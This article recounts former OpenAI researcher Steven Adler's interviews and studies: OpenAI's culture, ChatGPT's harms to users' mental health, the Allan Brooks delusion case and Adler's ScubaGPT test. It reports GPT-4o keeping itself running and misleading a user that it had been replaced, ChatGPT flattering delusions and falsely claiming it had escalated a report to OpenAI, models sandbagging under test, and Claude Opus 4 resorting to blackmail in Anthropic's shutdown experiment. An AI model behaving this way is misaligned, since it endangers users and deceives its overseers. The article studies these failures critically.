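# Steven Adler's interviews and media appearances on AI safety after OpenAI

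## Adler's years at OpenAI and his account of its culture

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from December 2020 until late 2024. He led safety work on its products, helped bring GPT-4 to its first outside users, and later ran tests for dangerous abilities in its models. Since leaving, he has written a newsletter, published his own studies, and given many interviews about how AI companies behave.

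Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Under its charter, OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and values its developers intend. Adler believes that no company yet knows how to align an AGI, and most of what he says about OpenAI's culture concerns whether the company acts as though it believes this too.

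### Four jobs and a departure

Adler came to OpenAI from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and outside groups, where he had been chief of staff. Before that he was a management consultant, according to *Steven Adler*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The fullest account of his time at OpenAI is *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a two-hour interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When Adler arrived, about 180 people worked at OpenAI, some 30 of them on the applied team, which turned research into products. The company had recently begun selling access to GPT-3, an early language model.

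His first job was in product safety, where he decided which uses of the models to allow, wrote the policies, and worked out how to catch violations. OpenAI had no content policy at the time, but it had a content filter, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that Adler remembers as really inaccurate but the best the company had. He found that adjusting the confidence level at which the filter flagged text made it stricter where it mattered and less of a nuisance to customers. He then worked on a replacement, and on the moderation tool that outside developers later used to screen text. The 2021 trouble over erotica, which he described years later in *The New York Times*, happened while he had this job.

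Next he led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for early customer trials. The raw model disappointed people because it was so hard to steer. Once OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, Adler was impressed and also "vaguely frightened", less by GPT-4 itself than by where the trend pointed. He recalls that the staff were split. Some wanted to know whether anyone could use GPT-4 to do harm. Others feared that releasing it would set off a race between companies, and thought another month of testing for harmful uses would not resolve that concern. OpenAI took the second worry seriously enough to commission a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate how the public would react to a high-profile or a quiet launch.

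After GPT-4 he moved to the governance team, where he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, led the work on dangerous capability evaluations. These test whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as help make a biological weapon. Most tests of language models were then multiple-choice quizzes, but his team built longer, interactive ones. They also kept each task separate from the tools and prompting used with the model, because a model can fail for trivial reasons. GPT-3.5 often failed tasks only because it misplaced brackets in its output, which anyone who wanted to misuse it could have fixed in an afternoon.

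In his last job at OpenAI, Adler researched AI agents and "AGI readiness" under Miles Brundage. This included work on personhood credentials, which let people prove online that a real person is behind an account without revealing who. Brundage left in late 2024, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, and Adler left as well. Campbell also resigned, which TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* attributes to a shift in workplace culture after key staff left.

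Adler made his exit public on Monday, 27 January 2025, in a post on X. He called the AGI race "a very risky gamble" and wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", as Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported for *Fortune*. The timing helped the post travel. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just rattled American investors with a cheap and very capable model, and they sold heavily that same Monday. Adler did not answer *Fortune*'s request for details in time, so the first coverage rested on a few sentences. The detail came later:

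- 28 January 2025: *Fortune* reports his post.
- 8 May 2025: The Cognitive Revolution publishes the interview on OpenAI's history, culture and legal structure.
- 21 May 2025: he records a conversation on the AI arms race, China and OpenAI's mission with the author of the *Nonzero* newsletter, Wright, in *OpenAI and the AI Arms Race (Robert Wright & Steven Adler)*.
- Also in 2025: interviews with the campaign group ControlAI, Lawfare, *WIRED* and the Future of Life Institute's podcast, TechCrunch's reports on his studies, and the essay in *The New York Times*.

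### From a lab with products to a business with a lab

Adler's central claim about the culture is that OpenAI went from being mainly a research lab to mainly a product company while he was there. When he joined, he says, the product side was an afterthought, a way to raise money for the nonprofit's mission. Trainers told new staff that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also a product company. Perhaps halfway through his time there, an opening speaker at an offsite meeting on safety told the room that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab.

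The reversal startled Adler enough that he counted how many of the people present had worked at OpenAI before it had a commercial business. About four of the 60 or 70 had. Adler himself joined after GPT-3 went on sale.

The count comes from Adler's memory of one meeting, and it measures turnover. Any company that grows that fast will have few long-time employees in any meeting, whatever has happened to its values, and Adler himself calls the change of cohort understandable. The speaker's sentence seems to me better evidence than the count, because the speaker chose those words for an audience of safety staff and apparently expected no one to react.

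He also describes how such a change happens without anyone deciding on it. When he interviewed for his job, OpenAI asked candidates which parts of its charter appealed to them and which they disagreed with. He talked about the "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a like-minded organisation that was close to AGI and help it instead. He took the clause entirely seriously, and now wonders if that was naive. A company that hires thousands of people cannot easily have that conversation with each of them, and he thinks OpenAI should put more into teaching new staff what alignment is and what is at stake.

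In the same interview, Labenz asked whether OpenAI was aiming for AI that improves itself. Adler said that OpenAI clearly believed in automating engineering, but that people there did not share a view of what would follow, and some colleagues did not take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously at all. Those who did mostly took it on faith that progress would stay slow enough to control. They had intuitions about bottlenecks, but he knew of no analysis of how a company with money at stake would get around them. He acknowledged that such an analysis might exist in private and that their faith might be justified.

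### The Anthropic split, and other things he knows second-hand

Adler's first weeks at OpenAI coincided with its worst crisis up to then. Within about a week of his start, his manager, Mira Murati, scheduled a meeting to tell him that a group was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. About seven people left at first, including two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors. Adler remembers departures continuing for two or three months, rather than the single walkout outsiders tend to picture. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was among those who left in that period, and Adler recalls a feeling of freefall as people wondered how many more would go. During later crises, people at OpenAI cited this one as proof that the company could survive.

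Adler warns that his account of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI is second-hand and "refracted in a bunch of ways", since most of the argument took place before he arrived. As he understands it, they thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early, before it had the technical means to govern how people used GPT-3 and before anyone had thought through what role such systems should play in people's lives. They did not object to selling AI as such. Labenz had heard that the founders wanted research while OpenAI wanted products, and he pointed out that Anthropic now sells products just as hard. This fits Adler's account better than the one Labenz had heard, but it doesn't confirm Adler's, since people who object to commerce can change their minds once they have employees to pay.

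He shows the same restraint about the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed eight later departures, including that of the cofounder John Schulman. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the magazine that nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. Asked what went wrong, Adler said he had no special insight and took Leike at his word. He did not think computing power was the only problem, although *Fortune* had reported that the team never got the 20 percent share OpenAI had promised it. He knew that changes to the company's policy on military work had caused angst and that some colleagues considered such work virtuous, but said he did not know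 how staff felt about the partnership with the defence company Anduril.

These refusals make the rest of his account easier to trust. They also show that he cannot vouch for much of the familiar story about OpenAI's decline.

### Why he thinks silence from the staff proves little

Adler gives two reasons why people inside OpenAI might not speak up, even anonymously, if things there were as bad as its critics say.

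Adler expects that very few people know exactly what is going on at the frontier, and that few of them are safety staff. OpenAI always restricted access to some things, such as the files that make up a trained model, but it closed off much more over his four years there. The early restrictions were crude and broad, and he considers the later, finer ones an improvement. Even so, while he was working on AGI readiness, which meant preparing for what was coming, he sometimes could not tell which model would be ready when or what it would be able to do.

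The other reason is that employees don't know what their colleagues think. Adler cites a former teammate, Richard Ngo, who has analysed coups and other political upheavals and found that uncertainty about what other people believe strongly affects whether they happen. OpenAI employees once had ways to raise a concern anonymously with colleagues and see how many shared it. Those disappeared as the company grew, so an employee who is worried may think no one else is.

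Until the spring of 2024, departing staff also had a financial reason to keep quiet, though Adler does not mention it in this interview. From 2019 or earlier, OpenAI required them to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. This became public only because Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox.

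I find the argument persuasive as far as it goes, but if hardly anyone inside can see the frontier, then a former employee's alarm about it is also weak evidence. Adler has had no inside view since late 2024.

The question of what staff may know and share came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and gone outside its established procedures, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that everything depended on the kind of information involved. OpenAI had not said what kind it was. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were dismissed for an ordinary breach or for raising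 a warning, and colleagues deciding whether to speak out are likely to assume it was for a warning.

### Nonprofit control and the court brief

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 and 2025, its leaders tried to change that arrangement. Elon Musk, a cofounder, was suing the company, and Adler and eleven other former employees filed an amicus brief in the case, a submission that gives the court the views of people who are not parties to the lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit's control had been central to OpenAI's success and should continue.

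Adler's own reasoning, as he explained it to Labenz, starts from OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would stay in charge. He said people relied on that promise when they decided, for instance, whether to take a job there. Labenz added that during the Anthropic crisis, OpenAI's leadership held the company together partly by reaffirming its nonprofit status and its mission.

The nonprofit's board is legally bound to the mission of benefiting humanity, while an ordinary company's board answers to its shareholders. OpenAI compares its technology to electricity in importance, and Adler said that if the comparison is right, the nonprofit's board should obviously govern it. He called OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit would continue to exist with plenty of money "hiding the ball". A rich charity that funds good work in education or science has no say over whether the company releases a dangerous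 model, and he doubted that any amount of money could make up for losing that say.

Adler concludes that the nonprofit must have limited the business, since OpenAI was going to great trouble to remove it and would have had no reason to do so otherwise.

Investors' willingness to pay to remove a control doesn't quite prove that it has constrained them, because they would also pay to remove one that might do so some day. Adler partly concedes this when he says that people need only believe in the constraint. In the one major test of the nonprofit's power, its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back five days later. This can be read as evidence that the control was already ineffective or as a reason to strengthen it. Either way, the legal duty alone did not decide the outcome.

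OpenAI made concessions within weeks of the brief. Metacast's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* (2025), a podcast directory's entry, dates the interview's release to 8 May 2025, and Labenz says in his introduction that the company had changed its plan on the Monday of that week. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit would keep control of it and own a large block of shares. Labenz thought this looked like a clear win for Adler and the others. He was surprised that reactions online ranged from cautious optimism to outright cynicism, with some people suspecting a play on words, and he took them as a sign of how little trust remained between the company and its former staff. Adler had recorded his part before the news.

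Adler had gone to court against OpenAI's plans, but he is charitable about the people who run it, as Labenz notes. He says he doesn't know what motivates them. His best guess is that at least some of them see safer things they could do but feel unable to do them, because rivals won't wait and partners, including Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, have their own interests. When a company's practice falls short of its published promises, he tends to suspect confusion between teams before malice. Like Brundage, he wants even a public that actively distrusts a company's leaders to be able to check that the company's practices are safe.

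### David Robinson's resignation

Adler's first-hand knowledge is now two years old, but it can be partly checked against a more recent insider's account. On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at the company. Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

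The two accounts are consistent on pace and turnover. Robinson describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thinks it needs. At the offsite, Adler counted few people who remembered OpenAI before it had a business. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson calls himself one of the company's longest-serving employees, though he would have joined in about the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made it famous.

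Like Adler, Robinson speaks well of his colleagues. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that they are smart and hard-working and try to choose well. But while Adler mostly blames competition, which puts any company that slows down at a disadvantage, Robinson blames OpenAI's method and a gap in its expertise. The company releases systems, watches for problems and then patches its safeguards. He argues that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He also never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to run the way those industries do, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot turn into a disaster.

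The two diagnoses seem to call for different remedies. A company can hire reactor engineers without consulting its rivals, but it cannot end a race alone. However, Robinson also says that he and his colleagues were too busy sprinting to consider big changes, let alone make them, and he concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside, which brings his position close to Adler's. The published extracts from his essay neither support nor contradict Adler on the nonprofit's control or on secrecy between teams.

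The essay drew the usual suspicion about its author's motives. According to 爱范儿, some readers on X wanted every such letter to state how much stock its author held and had sold, and a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, joked that people in AI speak up once they have made enough money. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. It is fair to ask whether he had a financial motive, but the answer doesn't affect whether OpenAI employs anyone who has run a reactor.

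OpenAI's reply addressed part of the substance. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That same week, as Constantin notes, OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which supports Pusateri's claim and suggests that the product side does not always win. But Robinson's main examples were agents that had gone out of control during testing and agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cancelling a launch does not prevent harm that a model causes before anyone has proposed to launch it. Pusateri partly conceded this, since the first of the "significant changes" he listed was tighter security in the research and testing environments.

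## Harm to users and the demand that OpenAI prove its fixes

David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI releases systems first and patches them later also fits the first crisis Adler handled there. In spring 2021, soon after he took charge of product safety, a new monitoring system found sexual role-play in a text adventure game that a prominent customer had built on GPT-3. Players typed what they wanted to do, and the model continued the story. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd, according to *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of Adler's later essay for *The New York Times*. Some of the stories involved children or violent abductions.

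Players started many of these scenes, but sometimes the model did. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely, and the customer had trained GPT-3 further on interactive stories. Adler told *WIRED* that someone who went through the training data found characters who abducted people, much like those in the game. A player who wanted an ordinary adventure could therefore run into a kidnapper that neither OpenAI nor the customer had intended.

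OpenAI spent months debating how much freedom to give users, then banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says the staff worried about how attached some users became to chatbots, thought volatile sexual exchanges could endanger people with mental health problems, and had no tools for managing this safely. He says they did not object to erotica itself. He gave that explanation four years later, in an essay about mental health. Since the material that set off the debate included sexual content about children, Adler may have given attachment more weight than the staff did at the time.

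### Why Adler would not take Altman's word

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was ready to lift the ban for verified adults. *OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT* (Romero, 2025) reproduces his post, which said the company could safely relax most restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. Adler's essay appeared two weeks later.

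Adler objects that Altman offered little evidence for a claim that only OpenAI can check. Outsiders can test how ChatGPT replies to them, but they can't see how many of its users are in trouble or whether that number is falling, so they have to decide whether to trust the company. Adler believes OpenAI wants its products to be safe, and he does not argue that ChatGPT should never write erotica.

Adler thinks OpenAI's record is a reason not to trust it. In spring 2025 it released, then withdrew, a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' extreme delusions, such as a belief that the FBI was after them. This was a severe case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers had known about sycophancy for years, and Adler estimates that checking for it costs less than $10 in computing power. OpenAI admitted that it had not tested for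 sycophancy. Users continued to fall into delusions after the company replaced that version.

Adler thinks the stakes are too high for OpenAI to offer only a general assurance. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before killing himself sued OpenAI in August 2025. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. Police shot him dead in April 2025 when he reportedly charged at them with a knife (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Journalists call such delusions "AI psychosis" when they develop or worsen during long chatbot conversations, but the term is not a diagnosis. Taylor already had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, so we cannot conclude from his death that ChatGPT made him ill. Psychiatrists whom Adler interviewed warned, however,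 that chatbots can worsen existing delusions.

Adler wants OpenAI to publish recurring reports on its users' mental health, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do with other safety data. He thinks laws may be needed too, because competition tempts companies to cut corners. He also sees mental health harms as an early test of whether companies can manage risks that are harder to detect. People can see and count mental health crises, but some models can already detect when they are being tested and perform below their ability. If a company can't show that it has the mental health problem under control, he sees little reason to trust it to handle models that conceal their abilities.

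Such reports need a standard to measure against. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, provides one, and it already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the spring version. Critics could therefore point to a broken rule instead of arguing about how friendly a chatbot ought to be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an added rule that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. But readers can't tell from a rule how often a model breaks it. Adler told Nolan that companies need to spell out what they don't want, measure whether it is happening, and then act. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but skipped measuring whether its models were sycophantic.

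### What OpenAI's percentages can show

OpenAI published its first estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of crisis on 27 October 2025, the day before Adler's essay appeared. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, which allows the percentages to be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
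|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total.

The word "possible" matters because some of the users OpenAI counts may not be in crisis. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10 million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that the company's classifier catches 90 percent of them, or 1,800. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else, that adds about 5,000 people. It would then flag 6,800 users, or 0.07 percent, of whom only about a quarter are in crisis. These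 error rates are invented. OpenAI may have corrected for its real ones, but it did not publish them. The classifier can also miss people in crisis, which would push the true figure up.

epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations which found that the share concerned with mental health depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined that category. Only 0.21 percent met their conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

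OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07 percent can't show whether psychosis is more or less common among ChatGPT's users than in the general population. If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025) puts the share of people who will have a psychotic episode at around 3 percent, but that figure covers a far longer period than a week. Even a yearly rate would not be comparable, because OpenAI did not say how many of the people it flags in one week were also flagged the week before. The share of users showing signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.07 percent, if the same people were flagged every week, to 52 times that, or about 3.6 percent, if they were different people each week. Almost any yearly rate of psychosis in the general population falls within that range.

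Adler's main complaint about the figures was that they came without earlier ones for comparison. A reader in October 2025 could not tell whether 0.07 percent was double the spring's rate or half of it. Head counts alone would not show this either, because they also rise as the number of users grows. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. At one billion, the same rates would yield 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with possible suicidal planning, with no change in the risk to each user.

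OpenAI may not have had an earlier figure. *The New York Times* found that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress when the trouble began, according to extracts in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that also reproduces much of Adler's own work. OpenAI could still have run its new classifiers on a sample of old chats. It also cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones because its methods would change. That warning is reasonable, but the usual remedy is to apply the old and new methods to the same data for one period and publish both results.

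A trend would still not establish a cause. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an online essay, argues that ChatGPT has so many users that some will inevitably have a first psychotic break around the time they start using it. Adler concedes that in a group this large, some people would be in crisis whatever the chatbot did. To separate coincidence from harm, OpenAI could compare the rate of crises among users in the weeks before, during and after it released the sycophantic version in the spring. The users would have changed very little in that time and the model a lot, so a jump in the rate would be fairly strong evidence that the model caused harm.

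Altman had some evidence that things had improved. OpenAI estimated that its October model gave 65 percent fewer replies that fell short of its mental health rules than the August version of GPT-5. On deliberately hard conversations, automated graders scored the October model as following the rules 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o, the model behind many of the worst cases, found 39 percent fewer undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and the October model still gave well over half as many undesired replies as GPT-4o.

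These figures describe ChatGPT's replies, but Adler was asking what happens to the people who read them. He had also warned, in a post that Raicu quotes, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI gave a before-and-after comparison for the replies, which had improved, but gave no such comparison for the users.

### The Allan Brooks chats

Adler's evidence on what a delusional conversation looks like comes from one case, which he studied in full. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who ran a small business and had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. The conversation exceeded a million words over 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and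 urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him recognize the delusion.

Adler read about the case in the press, contacted Brooks and got the whole transcript. He was most disturbed by what happened after Brooks realised that none of it was true. Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked whether that was true, it confirmed that it was and added that it had manually triggered a moderation flag. A few hours later it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

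ChatGPT could not do any of this. Adler knew that from his four years at OpenAI, but he told Nolan the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not, but few users could have checked this way. In *Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler also mentions a man who died in April, evidently Taylor, who had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

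Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He reported severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He answered that this was not about personality settings and asked for the trust and safety or legal team. He next received a stock explanation that chatbots make mistakes and a suggestion to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

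Adler also tested whether OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In March 2025, the company and the MIT Media Lab released classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being. He ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages from the Brooks conversation. The classifiers marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent as affirming his uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

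The percentages are striking, but they come from one conversation already known to have gone wrong. Judging whether the classifiers would work as an alarm also requires knowing how often they flag harmless chats, since someone who asks for help with a wedding speech may get plenty of agreement and praise too. Rates that high across a long conversation are probably a better signal than any single message, and a company could use them to choose which chats a person should review first.

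Adler's stronger claim is that OpenAI had these tools but did not connect them to any process that would have made it act. He inferred this from outside the company, and Zeff could not establish whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time. The *Times* finding that OpenAI was not yet looking for signs of distress supports Adler's claim.

### Remedies, and whether they work

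Most of Adler's proposals address something that went wrong for Brooks. He proposes that chatbots give accurate answers about what they can do, and that support teams have enough people to recognise a serious report. He says companies should run the classifiers they already have and look for users at risk. They should also nudge people to start new chats more often, since OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. He also recommends conceptual search, which finds passages with a similar meaning even if they share no keywords. After one report like Brooks's, staff could use it to look for other users in the same kind of conversation.

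OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. It listed referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics, and reminders to take breaks in long sessions. GPT-5 also came with a router that can send sensitive conversations to safer models. Adler recognised this as a version of what he had asked for. OpenAI did not explain in its statement why the support team had misunderstood Brooks's messages. Staffing may be a wider problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

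Adler thinks the problem can be solved. He told Nolan that he did not consider these failures intrinsic to AI, and that the delusions follow too much of a pattern to be a glitch. He thinks the number that continue depends on what companies do.

Later tests mostly support him. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users, many of them written as hard cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model. Three older models, GPT-4o (which Brooks had used), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, did so in 69 to 82 percent. Transluce could test the older models only through the developers' interface, where safeguards may differ from those in the apps people used, and it relied on automated judges for scoring. Even so,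 a drop that large is hard to attribute to the method. The spread among new models also suggests that much depends on how a company trains them. An earlier comparison by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London supports this too. Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did much better, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

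### The lawsuit, adult mode and OpenAI's later figures

Brooks sued OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025, in one of seven cases that two legal groups filed together. The plaintiffs accuse the company of rushing GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. Because a court can order a company to hand over internal records, the case could reveal what OpenAI's systems flagged while Brooks was using ChatGPT. Adler could only reconstruct those flags.

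OpenAI had said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, according to a *Times* passage in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It postponed the launch of adult mode in December 2025 and again in March 2026, and The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) described the feature as still unreleased that April. OpenAI said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. The delay gave Adler roughly the outcome he wanted on erotica, but not the proof of safety he had asked for.

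OpenAI's later publications have mostly continued to measure replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, a May 2026 update, introduced short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. It doesn't give the starting level, so the rate could have risen from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. The update covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions like Brooks's, and it doesn't estimate how many users are in crisis. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after working with more than 80 mental health experts, lets outsiders grade models' replies. That partly addresses Adler's complaint about having to take the company's word, but a benchmark of replies can't show whether fewer users are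 in trouble.

*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. This is the closest thing to the recurring report Adler asked for, but it covers only teenagers.

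## Self-preservation in GPT-4o and the limits of safety testing

A few weeks after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, Adler tested another way the product might fail people who rely on it. He wanted to know whether GPT-4o, its default model, would keep itself running at the cost of a user's safety. Adler published the results on 11 June 2025 in a post titled *Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?*

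### The ScubaGPT experiment

Adler told GPT-4o to play ScubaGPT, software that divers rely on to stay safe. He then said he wanted to replace it with another program that made better decisions in life-threatening situations. GPT-4o could let the safer program take over, or it could stay in place and lead the diver to believe it had been replaced (Zeff, 2025, *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios*, TechCrunch). In other versions, it played a pilot's safety software, helped diabetics manage their blood sugar, or worked on strategy to keep soldiers safe.

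GPT-4o kept itself in place up to 72 percent of the time in some versions of the test and only 18 percent in others, depending on the job and the wording. The press reports don't give the number of runs. With 25 runs, a result of 72 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 52 to 86 percent. With 1,000, the range would narrow to between 69 and 75 percent. But even with 25 runs of each version, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 72 and 18 percent, so the framing almost certainly mattered.

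Adler did not find the behaviour in o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He thought this might be because of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's technique of having a model reason about the company's safety policies when a request might be unsafe. GPT-4o lacks this step.

GPT-4o had no real software to replace, and Adler came up with the idea of faking the replacement. The study therefore shows which of two options the model picks, but not whether it would think of such a deception itself.

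Press coverage omitted or distorted some of these details. Zeff reported both percentages and the o3 result, but opened by saying that OpenAI's models would go to "great lengths" to avoid shutdown, which overstates a choice between two listed options. iAfrica reported the 72 percent figure but not the 18 percent, and described a share of answers as a share of scenarios. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* omitted the percentages and opened by claiming that ChatGPT can do "whatever it needs to self preserve", but quoted Adler's caveat that the model could tell it was in a test. Adler's own subtitle had invited this kind of coverage with a conditional warning of a "survival instinct". He told Zeff that self-preservation was a real concern today, "just not in a catastrophic sense".

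### A drive, a role or a misunderstanding

GPT-4o may have a stable drive to keep operating. It may instead have been continuing a familiar story in which a machine resists its makers' plan to switch it off. Or it may have been confused about which instruction took priority, since Adler asked it to play ScubaGPT and then asked ScubaGPT to step aside.

If GPT-4o has a stable drive to preserve itself, self-preserving behavior should appear across jobs and wordings, including dull ones that don't hint at a machine under threat. If the model is telling a story, the behavior should fade when researchers remove the drama, and should appear just as readily when another character is under threat. If the model is confused, the behavior should stop once the instructions are plain and it can confirm who gave them.

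Adler's results are evidence against a strong, constant drive for self-preservation, because they changed so much with the scenario. GPT-4o could still have a weak drive that other considerations can outweigh.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that a capable agent needs no built-in drive to survive, because it will work out that it has to survive to reach whatever goal people have given it. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that intelligence doesn't have to work like this, since a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't start gathering resources and guarding against interruption. Whoever is right in general, Hinton's argument doesn't explain ScubaGPT's behavior. Its goal was to keep divers safe and the new program was better at that, so an agent pursuing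 only that goal would have accepted being replaced.

Anthropic's experiments in 2025 are harder to interpret on this point. According to Lawfare, the company gave 16 leading models a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and control of an invented firm's email. It then made misconduct look like the way to achieve the goal or avoid shutdown. When Claude Opus 4 learned that an AI with different goals would replace it, it tried to blackmail the person responsible 96 percent of the time, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The model stood to lose both its place and its goal, so the figure can't show which loss motivated the blackmail. Adler's design separates these motives better because the replacement shared ScubaGPT's purpose.

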